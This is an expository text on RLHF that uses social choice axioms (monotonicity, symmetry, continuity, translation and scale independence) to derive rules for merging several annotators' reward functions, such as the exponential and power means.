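# Axioms for merging annotators' reward functions in reinforcement learning from human feedback

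## Several annotators, one reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their responses. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to score any response, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce responses with high scores. Each response gets a single score, but annotators often want different things, so a developer has to merge their preferences. Social choice theory, the study of how people can turn their separate preferences into a joint decision, offers a way to choose a merging method. One writes down conditions, or axioms, that an acceptable method should satisfy, and then works out which methods satisfy them.

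### From comparisons to a trained model

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide the usual pipeline into three stages. First, the developer fine-tunes a pretrained language model on answers that people have written, which teaches it to follow instructions. Writing ideal answers is slow, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness there may be no single right answer. In the second stage, people therefore only compare responses, and the developer fits a reward model to their choices. In the third, the developer uses reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its responses score well. Lambert (2025), in a textbook of the same title, writes that annotators often mark how strongly they prefer a response, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers mostly discard the strength and keep only which response won.

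Fitting a reward model takes an assumption that connects choices with rewards. Usually it is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(y) is the reward of response y, the probability that an annotator prefers y to another response y′ is the logistic function of the difference:

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

If an annotator's reward is 3 for one response and 2 for another, the difference is 1, and the annotator picks the first response with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. In training, the developer uses this formula to search for the reward function that makes a large set of recorded choices most probable. In practice, the reward model is a language model whose output layer has been replaced with one that returns a single number.

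The formula uses only differences between rewards, as Liu and colleagues point out. Rewards of 103 and 102 therefore predict exactly the same choices as 3 and 2, and the data don't determine the zero point. The size of a difference reflects how consistently an annotator chooses one option over the other. It is evidence of how much the annotator cares only if people choose more consistently when they care more.

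For the third stage it helps to see the language model as a policy, a rule that gives each prompt x a probability distribution over responses. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second is the KL penalty, which uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far π has moved from a reference model π_ref, typically the model from the first stage. The positive number τ sets how strongly the penalty discourages this movement. Without the penalty, the policy may drift towards responses that the reward model mistakenly scores too highly.

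RLHF dominated the late phase of training known as post-training around the release of ChatGPT. Lambert writes that it is now one component among several, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. Reward models are now left largely with style and preferences that no program can check, which is also where people have the most room to differ. Some developers use a reward model without collecting comparisons. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, takes its rewards from an existing public reward model and uses only the prompts of a well-known preference dataset, not the human labels. A developer who does this inherits whatever merging of annotators' preferences went into the borrowed model.

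### Noise and disagreement

By the formula, the annotator with rewards 3 and 2 still picks the lower response about 27 times in 100. This is noise, and more labels average it out. Now add an annotator whose rewards for the same two responses are −1 and 0. This person prefers the second response 73 times in 100, and no quantity of extra labels will bring the two together. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists three assumptions in the standard pipeline: people have a preference, the annotation task captures it, and aggregation recovers the true signal when annotators disagree. Where two people simply want different responses, there is no single true signal to recover. (The first two assumptions can fail as well, and keeping annotators apart does nothing to repair them: someone with no settled view yields labels that mean little.)

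*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an estimate of how much annotator disagreement is of this second kind. The researchers examined the individual labels of two datasets that had previously appeared only with merged labels. After setting aside cases where annotators had marked only ties or slight preferences, they found that annotators diverged on 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. They then read samples of these cases and sorted them by cause. Differences of taste over length played a part in 38% of the sampled cases in the first dataset and 44% in the second. For example, two responses to a prompt asking whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift were 356 and 53 words long. Errors in the responses played a part in 14% and 24% of cases, respectively. The sorting required judgement, and the researchers agreed with one another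 only moderately when they labelled the same cases, so the exact shares are less reliable than the broad finding that most disagreement is not carelessness.

Much of that concerns style. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger survey about values, with 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses to each: a model's default, two at opposite ends of a value dimension (secular against traditional, for instance) and a balanced one. In every country the typical participant came out near the middle, but a substantial share fell clearly on each side. The researchers had picked the responses to bring out such differences, so the survey does not measure how often they arise in ordinary annotation. Ordinary annotation may miss them, because annotators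 cannot reveal a preference for a response they never see. When the team sampled four responses from a language model in the usual way, in 60 to 80% of cases none of the four leaned towards traditional values, or towards what the researchers call survival values (economic and physical security).

Once annotators differ in this way, fitting one reward function is no longer pure estimation. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe it as preference aggregation. The default today is to pool all annotators' comparisons and fit a single function to them, which "optimizes an implicit aggregation rule" (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). The alternative is to learn a reward function for each annotator and then merge these functions by a rule the developer chooses.

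### Reward vectors and a running example

From here on, an annotator is a person or a group that counts as one party. Each annotator i has an individual reward function, which scores every response to a prompt by how much that annotator favours it. A response's reward vector, r = (r_1, ..., r_N), lists its scores from all N annotators. An aggregation rule turns reward vectors into a ranking of responses, often by first computing a single number for each response, called the merged reward.

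Consider one prompt, three annotators and three responses, with the annotators' zeros and units already settled:

| Response | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 3 | −1 | 1.67 | −1 |
| Y | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Z | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a user writes about a bereavement. Reply X is warmly religious, and two annotators love it but the third dislikes it. Reply Z is neutral, and Y falls between them. From the same three reward functions, a developer who merges by the mean trains the model towards X, while one who merges by the lowest reward trains it towards Z.

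The two developers disagree about whether annotator 3 should lose reward so that annotators 1 and 2 can gain it. Going from Z to Y gives annotators 1 and 2 one unit each and takes one unit from annotator 3. Going from Y to X repeats the trade, but annotator 3 now starts from 0 and the others from 2. Maximising the mean reward means accepting the trade both times, while maximising the lowest reward means refusing it both times. A developer could also coherently accept the first trade and refuse the second, which leads to Y.

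An axiom is a condition on the rule that must hold for every possible set of reward vectors, not just these three. A simple example is that swapping the annotators' names should change nothing. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, explain why axioms suit this problem. When there is no "ground truth" about the best response, one cannot grade a rule by its accuracy, but one can still ask which principles its results should follow. They also warn against applying results about elections unchanged. An election picks a winner from a fixed list of candidates that each voter can rank in full, whereas a reward model has to score responses no annotator has seen, using only a few comparisons per person. They therefore separate the problem of generalising preferences to new responses from that of aggregating them across people, and observe that RLHF research has worked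 almost exclusively on the first. In the approach described here, the individual reward functions do the generalising, so the rule only has to merge the vector each new response receives.

### Why numbers rather than rankings

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more alternatives, no rule for combining individual rankings into a collective one can meet four modest conditions at once. The conditions are that the rule always produces a transitive ranking, respects unanimous preferences, ranks each pair of alternatives using only people's rankings of that pair, and has no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences it follows whatever the others want.

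Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, restates the theorem for RLHF and concludes that no unique voting rule can align a model democratically. But the theorem concerns rules that use only rankings, and reward vectors contain more information. If Z in the example changes from (1, 1, 1) to (1, 1, 10), annotator 3 still ranks Z first, Y second and X last, and the others' rankings don't change. A rule that uses only rankings must therefore give the same result, but the mean of Z rises from 1 to 4 and overtakes X. Averaging rewards this way assumes that a unit of reward for annotator 3 is comparable with a unit for annotators 1 and 2, which preference comparisons alone do not establish.

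### Where the approach comes from

Welfare economists had long worked with such numbers. The best-known argument for adding them up is John Harsanyi's, from 1955, which *The Sign Estimator* (2025) applies to RLHF. Suppose each person's preferences over gambles obey the standard axioms of expected utility, society's preferences do too and treat everybody alike, and society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. Then society must rank gambles by the sum of individual utilities. Anyone who treats the rewards in the example as such utilities and still wants Z must reject one of these conditions. Later economists, including Amartya Sen and Hervé Moulin, studied families of rules for ranking vectors of utilities, ranging from the sum to the welfare of the worst-off person.

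Two papers from the spring of 2024 applied this apparatus to reward models learned from comparisons. In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, first circulated that March and revised in 2026, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) learn a reward function for each party and then choose a single policy. They use the power mean to merge the parties' expected rewards under the whole policy, not their rewards for each response. The power mean is a family that includes the plain mean, the geometric mean (Nash welfare) and, as a limit, the lowest value. They present their work as among the first theory of its kind, but note that Bakker and colleagues used welfare functions from this family in 2022 to fine-tune language models towards consensus.

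Park, Liu and colleagues followed in April 2024 with *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*. They merge the annotators' rewards for each response separately, and they justify their rules by six axioms from the social choice literature: monotonicity, symmetry, continuity, independence of unconcerned annotators, translation independence and the Pigou–Dalton principle. Their rules form a different family, the exponential mean, which also ranges from the plain mean towards the lowest reward. Adding the same constant to everybody's rewards leaves the exponential mean's ranking of responses unchanged, whereas the power mean's ranking is unchanged when all the rewards are multiplied by the same positive number.

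### The decisions in order

A developer who wants to merge explicitly faces a series of decisions, and the early ones limit the later.

1. Whose preferences count, and with what weight? Zhong and colleagues take the list of parties and their weights as given from outside, and no axiom on the merging rule will supply the list. Outsiders can seldom check the answer: *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that major developers virtually stopped describing their annotators after 2022.
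2. Will the dataset keep each annotator's identity next to the label? Without it nobody can reconstruct the reward vectors afterwards.
3. How will the individual reward functions be learned, given that one person labels only a few pairs? Both 2024 papers let all annotators share one set of learned features and fit only a short list of weights for each.
4. What zero and what unit will each annotator's rewards have?
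5. Which axioms should the rule satisfy? The choice can narrow the candidates to a single family.
6. Which member of the family? In the example, this settles how much annotator 3 may lose for the sake of the other two.
7. Does the rule apply to each response or to the policy's expected rewards, and how strong is the KL penalty?
8. What would count as success for each annotator separately, once the model is trained?

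## Monotonicity, symmetry, continuity and independence of unconcerned annotators

When we rank responses by their reward vectors, we assume that a response's merged reward depends only on the rewards the annotators give it. The response's wording matters only through its effect on those rewards, and the other responses the model could have given don't matter. Economists call this assumption welfarism. It follows from three simpler conditions, which make it clearer what a developer accepts by making it.

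### Why only the reward vector counts

Consider a more general kind of rule, one that may use every annotator's whole reward function and anything else about the responses, and returns a ranking. The three conditions on it are:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule gives a transitive ranking for every possible list of reward functions.
- **Pareto indifference:** if every annotator gives two responses equal rewards, the two responses tie.
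- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the ranking of two responses depends only on the annotators' rewards for those two.

The last condition is weaker than its namesake in Arrow's theorem, because it lets the rule use rewards and not just rankings.

The welfarism theorem covers rules with an unrestricted domain and at least three responses. Such a rule meets the other two conditions exactly when one fixed ranking of reward vectors determines how it ranks responses in every case. Blackorby and Bossert (2004) write in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that the result is implicit in a 1977 paper by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers, and that Peter Hammond stated it in 1979.

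The proof is short. Suppose the rule ranks x above y, whose reward vectors are u and v. Under some other list of reward functions, two different responses, z and w, have the same vectors u and v. Imagine a third list in which x and z both have u while y and w both have v. The rewards for x and y haven't changed, so x still ranks above y. By Pareto indifference x ties with z and y ties with w, so z ranks above w. The rewards for z and w are also what they were under the second list, so z ranks above w there too. Only the vectors mattered. (When the two pairs share a response, the argument takes a few more steps of the same kind.)

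The theorem excludes some methods that look reasonable, such as the Borda count, in which each annotator ranks the responses and gives each one a point for every response below it. Let x have rewards (1, 2) and y have (2, 1). If a third response has rewards (0, 1.5), x gets three points and y gets two. If it has (1.5, 0), y gets three and x gets two. Which of x and y wins therefore depends on the third response, even though that response loses in both cases. Rescaling each annotator's rewards to run from 0 to 1 over the responses on offer and then averaging them fails for the same reason, because adding an extreme response changes the scale used to compare the other two. A developer who accepts the theorem has to set the zeros and units of the annotators' rewards without reference to the particular responses being compared.

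Pareto indifference is the easiest of the three conditions to doubt. Suppose two medical answers both have rewards (2, 2, 2), but one contains a wrong dose that no annotator noticed. Under this condition, the two answers must be ranked equally. Blackorby and Bossert defend the condition with Robert Goodin's idea that one option should count as better only if it is better for somebody, since otherwise society makes "empty gestures". That defence works when the numbers capture everything that is good or bad for the people concerned, but annotators' rewards don't. It is therefore sensible to check facts and safety separately and use the merged reward for what annotators can judge.

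Rejecting Pareto indifference also has a limited effect. *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002) presents a result that goes back to Kevin Roberts. If a rule satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, ranks one response above another whenever everybody prefers it, and ignores a constant added to all rewards, then a continuous ranking of reward vectors still determines every comparison except those where that ranking has a tie. The wrong dose could therefore matter only in those ties.

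### Monotonicity

Under strict monotonicity, a reward vector r ranks above another vector s if r_i ≥ s_i for every annotator i and r_j > s_j for at least one annotator j. Weak monotonicity requires this only when r_i > s_i for every annotator i. Park and colleagues state the strict form for an increase in one annotator's reward while the others' rewards stay fixed. Applying this to one annotator at a time gives the general version.

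Economists call the two forms of monotonicity the strong and weak Pareto principles. A response is Pareto optimal if no other available response gives one annotator more reward without giving another less. Under a strictly monotonic rule, the top response is always Pareto optimal, because any response that gave one annotator more and none less would rank above it. The weak form guarantees only that no other response is better than the top one for every annotator.

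Maximin, which ranks by the lowest reward, satisfies weak monotonicity but not strict monotonicity. Suppose Z has rewards (1, 1, 1), as in the running example, and a revised version has (3, 3, 1). Two annotators gain and nobody loses, but the lowest reward is still 1, so a developer using maximin has no reason to train towards the revision.

A rule can fail the weak form too. Suppose a developer penalizes disagreement by scoring each response as the mean reward minus the variance. A response with rewards (0, 0) scores 0. A response with rewards (2, 8) has mean 5 and variance 9, so it scores −4 and loses, even though both annotators prefer it. This rule is a poor way to protect the worse-off annotator, who gets 0 from the winning response and would have got 2 from the other.

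A good reason to resist monotonicity is that some rewards shouldn't count in full. An annotator may enjoy a response because it insults people who aren't in the pool. If the other annotators are indifferent, strict monotonicity ranks that response first. d'Aspremont and Gevers point out the general problem that unanimous approval matters only if everyone affected has a say and understands the issue, and that altruistic or antisocial preferences can distort it. They mention "laundering" preferences before merging them, which seems the right stage to fix the problem. Once the developer has decided which annotators and rewards count, it is hard to justify ranking a response lower because someone likes it more.

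Monotonicity is not guaranteed when a developer never computes reward vectors. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports a proof by Ge and colleagues that a single linear Bradley–Terry model, fitted to pooled comparisons, can reverse a preference that all annotators share. Monotonicity also has a different meaning for rules that merge rankings. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025), it means that moving a response up in people's rankings must not lower its probability.

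### Symmetry

Symmetry, or anonymity, requires that a reward vector tie with every reordering of itself, so (3, 3, −1) ties with (−1, 3, 3). This axiom is meant to ensure impartiality, since the size of a reward should matter but not which annotator holds it.

A rule might add up rewards but count annotator 1's reward three times. If two responses have rewards (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.9, 0.9), the rule scores them 3 and 1.8 and picks the first, so two annotators each give up 0.9 to let one have 1. If annotators 1 and 2 swap places in the list, which changes only the numbering, the vectors become (0, 1, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.9), the scores become 1 and 3.6, and the rule picks the second response.

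*A choice-functional characterization of welfarism* (Nebel, 2024) raises the most interesting objection, which depends on separating two conditions. The weaker one says that reordering the people in the same way in both options leaves the choice between them unchanged. The stronger one is the axiom above. In Nebel's example with 100 people, person 1 has 100 units in the first option and the others have 1, 2, and so on up to 99. In the second, person 1 has 1 unit and the others have 2, 3, and so on up to 100. Moving to the second option means that person 1 loses 99 units and everybody else gains one. Both options contain the same numbers, so the stronger condition makes them tie. But many people would refuse to impose a severe loss on one person for any number of slight gains, whoever that person was. Nebel argues that this refusal is still impartial.

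A developer who wants a single score per response can't accept the weaker condition and reject the stronger one, though. Suppose a rule meets the weaker condition and ranks (1, 2, 3) above (2, 3, 1). If we shift every reward one place to the left in both vectors, the weaker condition ranks (2, 3, 1) above (3, 1, 2). Shifting again ranks (3, 1, 2) above (1, 2, 3). This ranking is circular, so no set of scores can reproduce it. The same argument works for any reordering of finitely many annotators, so with scores the weaker condition implies the stronger. Someone who sides with person 1 in Nebel's example is really objecting to transitive scoring.

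Symmetry applies only to entries in the reward vector, and an entry need not be one person. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026), a paper on systems that several agents share, treats anonymity as optional because some applications give agents different priorities in advance. In RLHF, the usual reason to treat entries differently would be group size. If annotator 1 stands for 900 users and annotator 2 for 100, treating the two entries alike gives each user in the small group nine times the influence of a user in the large group. The developer can weight the entries by 900 and 100, which gives up symmetry between groups, or give each user a separate entry, which preserves symmetry.

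Duplicate entries cause the opposite problem. In the running example, the plain mean picks X = (3, 3, −1) over Y = (2, 2, 0) and Z = (1, 1, 1). If annotator 3's rewards enter the list twice, all three responses have a mean of 1. If they enter three times, Z wins. That result is correct if the extra entries come from different people with the same tastes, but wrong if one person has three accounts. Symmetry treats both cases the same way, so the developer has to remove repeat accounts before merging. Maximin picks Z in every case, because copying an entry never changes the lowest reward.

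Treating annotators equally can mean treating users unequally if the pool of annotators is unrepresentative. Suppose half of a model's users belong to some group but 80 of its 100 annotators do. To give both halves of the user base the same total weight, the developer would have to weight each of the other 20 annotators four times as heavily. This would break symmetry among annotators to restore it among users. RLHF that discards annotators' identities still weights people implicitly, even if nobody chooses the weights. For this kind of RLHF, *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that the pooled model's "impact", which measures how strongly its choices favour each feature of the responses, is a weighted average of the impacts of the models one would fit to each person alone. Changing the weights of the training sources therefore changes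 how much each person benefits.

### Continuity

Continuity requires that, for any reward vector s, the set of vectors ranked at least as high as s and the set ranked at least as low are both closed. This means that if every vector in a convergent sequence ranks at least as high as s, so does the limit, and likewise for "at least as low".

Continuity is useful in practice because a developer estimates reward functions from a limited number of noisy comparisons, so the third decimal place of a reward means very little. d'Aspremont and Gevers describe continuity as a way to limit the effect of measurement errors on the ranking.

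Leximin shows what can happen without continuity. It ranks responses by their lowest reward, breaks ties by the second lowest, and so on. For example, one response might give annotators 1 and 2 rewards of (0, 10) and another (e, 1). If e is 0, the lowest rewards tie and the first response wins because 10 is greater than 1. If e is positive, however small, the second response wins because its lowest reward is higher. An error far too small to detect in annotator 1's reward can therefore change annotator 2's reward from 10 to 1.

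Park and colleagues describe continuity as the absence of abrupt changes in the collective decision, which is slightly too strong. Any rule that picks one response has to switch at some point as the rewards shift. Under the plain mean, the two responses have almost the same mean at that point, so choosing the wrong one lowers the mean reward only slightly. Leximin's ranking can't be expressed as a single number in this way. For every number a, leximin ranks (a, a + 2) above (a, a + 1), and both of them below (b, b + 1) whenever b is greater than a. A merged reward that reproduced this ranking would need a non-overlapping interval of the number line for each a. Every interval contains a fraction, and there are more real numbers than fractions, so there can't be enough non-overlapping intervals. A reward model can approximate leximin, but it can't output an exact leximin score.

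Some people want discontinuities, however. A developer might hold that no benefit to other annotators justifies pushing anyone below −5. Nebel mentions a related family of views, on which some amount of a higher good is better than any amount of a lower one. Such a priority is coherent, but a hard floor is difficult to use in RLHF because it gives enormous weight to whether an estimated reward is −4.99 or −5.01. If the limit protects something definite, such as a person's privacy, a separate check on the response would probably enforce it more reliably.

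Continuity doesn't rule out extreme sensitivity. The rule that compares sums of −exp(−10r_i) is continuous, but it ranks (e, 1) above (0, 10) as soon as e exceeds about five millionths. A developer worried about noise also has to check how steep the rule is.

### Independence of unconcerned annotators

An annotator is unconcerned by a choice between two responses if both give that annotator the same reward. Independence requires that the size of this shared reward not affect the ranking. Formally, suppose the reward vectors r and s agree for every annotator in some group M. If we give each member of M any new reward that is the same in both vectors, then r ranks at least as high as s exactly when it did before.

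Maximin violates independence of unconcerned annotators. It ranks the rewards (1, 2) and (1, 3) equally because the lowest reward is 1 in both. If annotator 1's reward is 5 in both instead, maximin ranks (5, 2) below (5, 3). Annotator 1 is indifferent between the two responses in each case, yet the level of annotator 1's reward determines whether the extra unit for annotator 2 affects the ranking.

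Independence is appealing partly because it reduces the information needed. d'Aspremont and Gevers observe that we don't need to know exactly who belongs to the group, as long as it includes everyone with an interest in the matter. A developer choosing between two answers about Portuguese grammar can leave out annotators who are indifferent between them. Independence is also useful in RLHF because comparisons don't fix the zero of anyone's rewards, so we can't tell from them whether an indifferent annotator's two rewards are both 0 or both 5. A rule that violates independence makes the result depend on that unknown number.

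With only two annotators, a strictly monotonic rule can't break independence. If one annotator gives both responses the same reward, the other's rewards determine the ranking. Blackorby and Bossert note that independence is therefore usually a separate requirement only with three or more people. The maximin example breaks independence with two annotators because maximin isn't strictly monotonic.

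For a strictly monotonic rule that fails with three annotators, take one of the Gini rules that Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, describe. It sorts the rewards, multiplies the highest by 1, the middle one by 3 and the lowest by 5, and adds up the results. Suppose annotator 3 has the same reward in both responses:

| Annotator 3's reward | Score of (4, 1, ·) | Score of (2, 2, ·) | Higher-ranked |
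|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 8 | (2, 2, 0) |
| 5 | 22 | 21 | (4, 1, 5) |

The developer trains towards one response or the other depending on the level of an annotator to whom it makes no difference.

These rules also provide the best argument against the axiom. When annotator 3 has 0, annotator 1 is the best off of the three, so a gain for annotator 1 gets the smallest weight. When annotator 3 has 5, annotator 1 is in the middle, and the same gain counts for more. Someone who thinks fairness depends on people's relative positions will find this reversal appropriate. That is a serious position for incomes, which everyone can state in the same currency, but it is weaker for annotators, because their relative positions depend on zeros that their comparisons don't reveal. A rule that satisfies independence can also still be quite egalitarian, since it can give a gain more weight when the person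 receiving it has a low reward, but that weight can't depend on how an unconcerned third person is doing.

### From the four axioms to a sum

With three or more annotators, strict monotonicity, symmetry, continuity and independence leave only one kind of rule. There must be a single continuous, strictly increasing function g such that r ranks at least as high as s exactly when

g(r_1) + g(r_2) + ... + g(r_N) ≥ g(s_1) + g(s_2) + ... + g(s_N)

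Marcus Fleming proved a version of this in 1952 and Gérard Debreu another in 1960. Blackorby and colleagues derive the form given here from an earlier theorem of Debreu's on continuous rankings and a 1968 theorem by W. M. Gorman on overlapping groups of variables. It is easy to check that every such sum meets the four axioms. Surprisingly, nothing else does, and a small example shows most of the reason.

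1. *Turn the ranking into a number.* Compare r with vectors that give every annotator the same reward c. If c is the highest reward in r, the constant vector ranks at least as high as r. If c is the lowest, it ranks at least as low. By continuity some c in between must tie with r, and by monotonicity only one can. That c can serve as the merged reward. Leximin fails here: it puts (0, 10) above (0, 0) but below (c, c) for every positive c, so no constant vector ties.

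2. *Look at annotators in pairs.* By independence, the ranking of changes that affect only annotators 1 and 2 is the same whatever annotator 3 has. By symmetry, any other two annotators follow the same ranking of pairs.

3. *Mark out equal steps.* Set g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1. Find the reward that, paired with 0, ties with the pair (1, 1). Suppose it is 4, and set g(4) = 2. Then find the reward that, paired with 0, ties with (4, 1). Suppose it is 7, and set g(7) = 3. Finer steps give the values in between, and continuity fills the remaining gaps. (If no reward is high enough to produce a tie, one starts with a smaller first step.)

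4. *Check that the steps add up.* If g is right, (7, 1) has to tie with (4, 4), because 3 + 1 = 2 + 2. Start from (7, 1, 0). Annotators 1 and 3 have 7 and 0, which tie with 4 and 1, so the whole vector ties with (4, 1, 1). Annotators 2 and 3 now have 1 and 1, which tie with 4 and 0, so that vector ties with (4, 4, 0). Annotator 3 has 0 at the beginning and at the end and drops out by independence. So (7, 1) does tie with (4, 4).

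Gorman's theorem establishes the last step in general. The example uses annotator 3 as an intermediary to move a step in reward from annotator 1 to annotator 2, which is impossible with only two annotators. For two people, the rule that adds the higher reward to three times the lower is strictly monotonic, symmetric and continuous, and therefore independent. It produces both ties from step 3, since (4, 0) and (1, 1) each score 4, and (7, 0) and (4, 1) each score 7. But (7, 1) scores 10 while (4, 4) scores 16. No function g can fit both ties and this difference, so the four axioms do not guarantee a sum for two people.

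Wakker (1991), in *Additive Representation for Equally Spaced Structures*, recounts how Debreu closed this gap by also requiring the hexagon condition. Take three rewards a, b, c for annotator 1 and three rewards p, q, t for annotator 2. If (b, p) ties with (a, q), and (c, p), (b, q) and (a, t) all tie, then (c, q) must tie with (b, t). The rule just described breaks the condition at a, b, c = 1, 4, 7 and p, q, t = 0, 1, 4. Blackorby and colleagues cover two annotators another way, by requiring a consistent family of rules for groups of every size. Replacing any subgroup's rewards with the constant reward that ties with them, as in step 1, must then make no difference to the whole group. Together with strict monotonicity, symmetry and continuity, this gives a sum with the same g for every number of annotators.

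A developer who drops symmetry but keeps the other three axioms still gets a sum, but each annotator may have a different function g_i. Weighting by group size is the special case g_i(r_i) = w_i g(r_i). A sum also has a computational advantage. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) uses the same four axioms to merge measures of how much power different people have, and notes that the resulting form allows stochastic approximation. In RLHF, a developer with thousands of annotators can therefore estimate the average of g(r_i) from a random sample of them. A minimum is much harder to estimate this way because the sample may well miss the annotator with the lowest value.

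The function g is unique apart from its own zero and unit: adding a constant to it or multiplying it by a positive number changes no ranking. Beyond that, the four axioms leave its shape open, and in the running example this is enough to leave all three responses in play. X = (3, 3, −1) ranks above Y = (2, 2, 0) exactly when

2 × (g(3) − g(2)) > g(0) − g(−1)

and Y ranks above Z = (1, 1, 1) exactly when

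2 × (g(2) − g(1)) > g(1) − g(0)

If g is a straight line, both inequalities hold and X comes first. If the slope of g falls by more than half over each of these intervals, both fail and Z comes first. If only the second inequality holds, Y comes first.

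## Translation independence and the choice of zero and unit

The four axioms do not determine the shape of g. A developer can narrow it down by asking which features of the reward numbers come from the annotators and which are conventions adopted while fitting the reward functions. The response the model learns to give shouldn't depend on a convention, so a natural requirement is that the ranking of responses stay the same when the convention changes. Each such requirement restricts g.

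### What comparisons reveal

The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between rewards, so comparisons don't determine the zero of r_i(x, y), annotator i's reward for response y to prompt x. If rewards of −1, 0 and 1 for X, Y and Z fit annotator 3's comparisons, then 4, 5 and 6 fit equally well. Because people compare responses to the same prompt, the zero can also change from one prompt to the next. A fitted reward model outputs definite numbers, but their zero comes from things like the network's starting weights, not from the annotator.

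Comparisons tell us more about the unit, though only with the help of an assumption. A more general version of the formula multiplies the difference by a positive number β_i, which describes how consistently annotator i chooses:

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β_i (r_i(x, y) − r_i(x, y′))))

An annotator's choices determine only the product of β_i and the difference in reward between two responses. The standard model sets β_i = 1 for everyone, so one unit of reward is the gap at which an annotator picks the better response 73 times in 100. Suppose annotator 3's preferences are as strong as before, but she reads more carefully and so picks Z over Y 88 times in 100. Her fitted rewards for X, Y and Z become −2, 0 and 2. All three responses now have a mean of 4/3, so X has lost its lead only because annotator 3 read more carefully.

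Even the relative size of two gaps depends slightly on the assumed noise. Choice rates of 73% and 88% correspond to gaps of 1 and 2 under the logistic formula. With normally distributed noise, the gaps are about 0.62 and 1.18, so the larger is 1.9 times the smaller instead of twice.

In their 2002 survey, d'Aspremont and Gevers ask which statements about people's levels and gains are meaningful. If we accept β_i = 1, we can meaningfully say that annotator 3 loses as much as annotator 1 gains when the response changes from Y to X. But we can't say that annotator 3 is worse off than annotator 1 under X, because adding 5 to all of annotator 3's rewards makes that false. Any rule that gives priority to the worst-off annotator has to compare levels in this way.

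### A common shift gives the exponential mean

Translation independence requires that the ranking of two reward vectors stay the same when the same constant is added to every annotator's reward in both. This is the right condition if the annotators share a zero whose position is arbitrary. Only one family of rules has the additive form and satisfies this condition.

1. If we add c to every reward, translation independence means that the sums of g(r_i + c) rank vectors in the same way as the sums of g(r_i). Since g is unique apart from its own zero and unit, g(t + c) = A(c)g(t) + B(c) for every t, where A(c) is positive.

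2. We can choose the zero of g so that g(0) = 0. Setting t = 0 then gives B(c) = g(c), and the equation becomes g(t + c) = A(c)g(t) + g(c).

3. Swapping t and c leaves the left-hand side unchanged. The two right-hand sides must therefore be equal, which rearranges to g(t)(A(c) − 1) = g(c)(A(t) − 1).

4. Suppose A(c) = 1 for every c. Then g(t + c) = g(t) + g(c), and the only increasing functions with this property are straight lines through the origin. The rule ranks by the plain mean.

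5. Otherwise, fix some c with A(c) ≠ 1. Step 3 now gives g(t) = K(A(t) − 1) for a constant K. Putting this back into step 2 gives A(t + c) = A(t)A(c), whose continuous positive solutions are A(t) = exp(αt). Hence g(t) = K(exp(αt) − 1), where α isn't 0 and K has the same sign as α so that g increases.

To turn the sum into a merged reward, we look for the single number that would tie with r if every annotator received it:

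(1/α) log((exp(αr_1) + ... + exp(αr_N)) / N)

This is the exponential mean, which approaches the plain mean as α approaches 0. It gives more weight to low rewards when α is negative and to high rewards when α is positive. Park and colleagues use this family to merge reward models. Fleurbaey and Zambrano (2025) call the inequality-averse half, where α is negative, the Kolm–Pollak family in *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion*.

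Adding c to every annotator's reward raises the exponential mean by exactly c, so the choice of common zero doesn't affect the ranking. The choice of common unit can. With α = −1, the merged rewards of X, Y and Z are 0.06, 0.86 and 1.00, so Z comes first. If the developer had assumed β_i = 2 for everyone, the same annotator choices would have produced rewards half as large. The merged rewards would then be 0.36, 0.55 and 0.50, and Y would come first. Halving every reward has the same effect on the ranking as halving α, so a value of α can be interpreted only if the unit is known.

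### A common rescaling gives power means

Scale independence requires that multiplying every reward by the same positive number never change a ranking. Here the rewards must be positive. There is no need for a new derivation, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. If we write each reward as r_i = exp(t_i), multiplying all rewards by λ adds log λ to every t_i. The function h(t) = g(exp(t)) therefore satisfies the equation in step 1, so h is either a straight line or an exponential. In terms of rewards, g(r) is either log r or, apart from its zero and unit, r^p/p for some p other than 0. The merged reward is the power mean:

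((r_1^p + ... + r_N^p) / N)^(1/p)

When g is the logarithm, the rule is the geometric mean, which ranks responses in the same order as the Nash product, r_1 × r_2 × ... × r_N.

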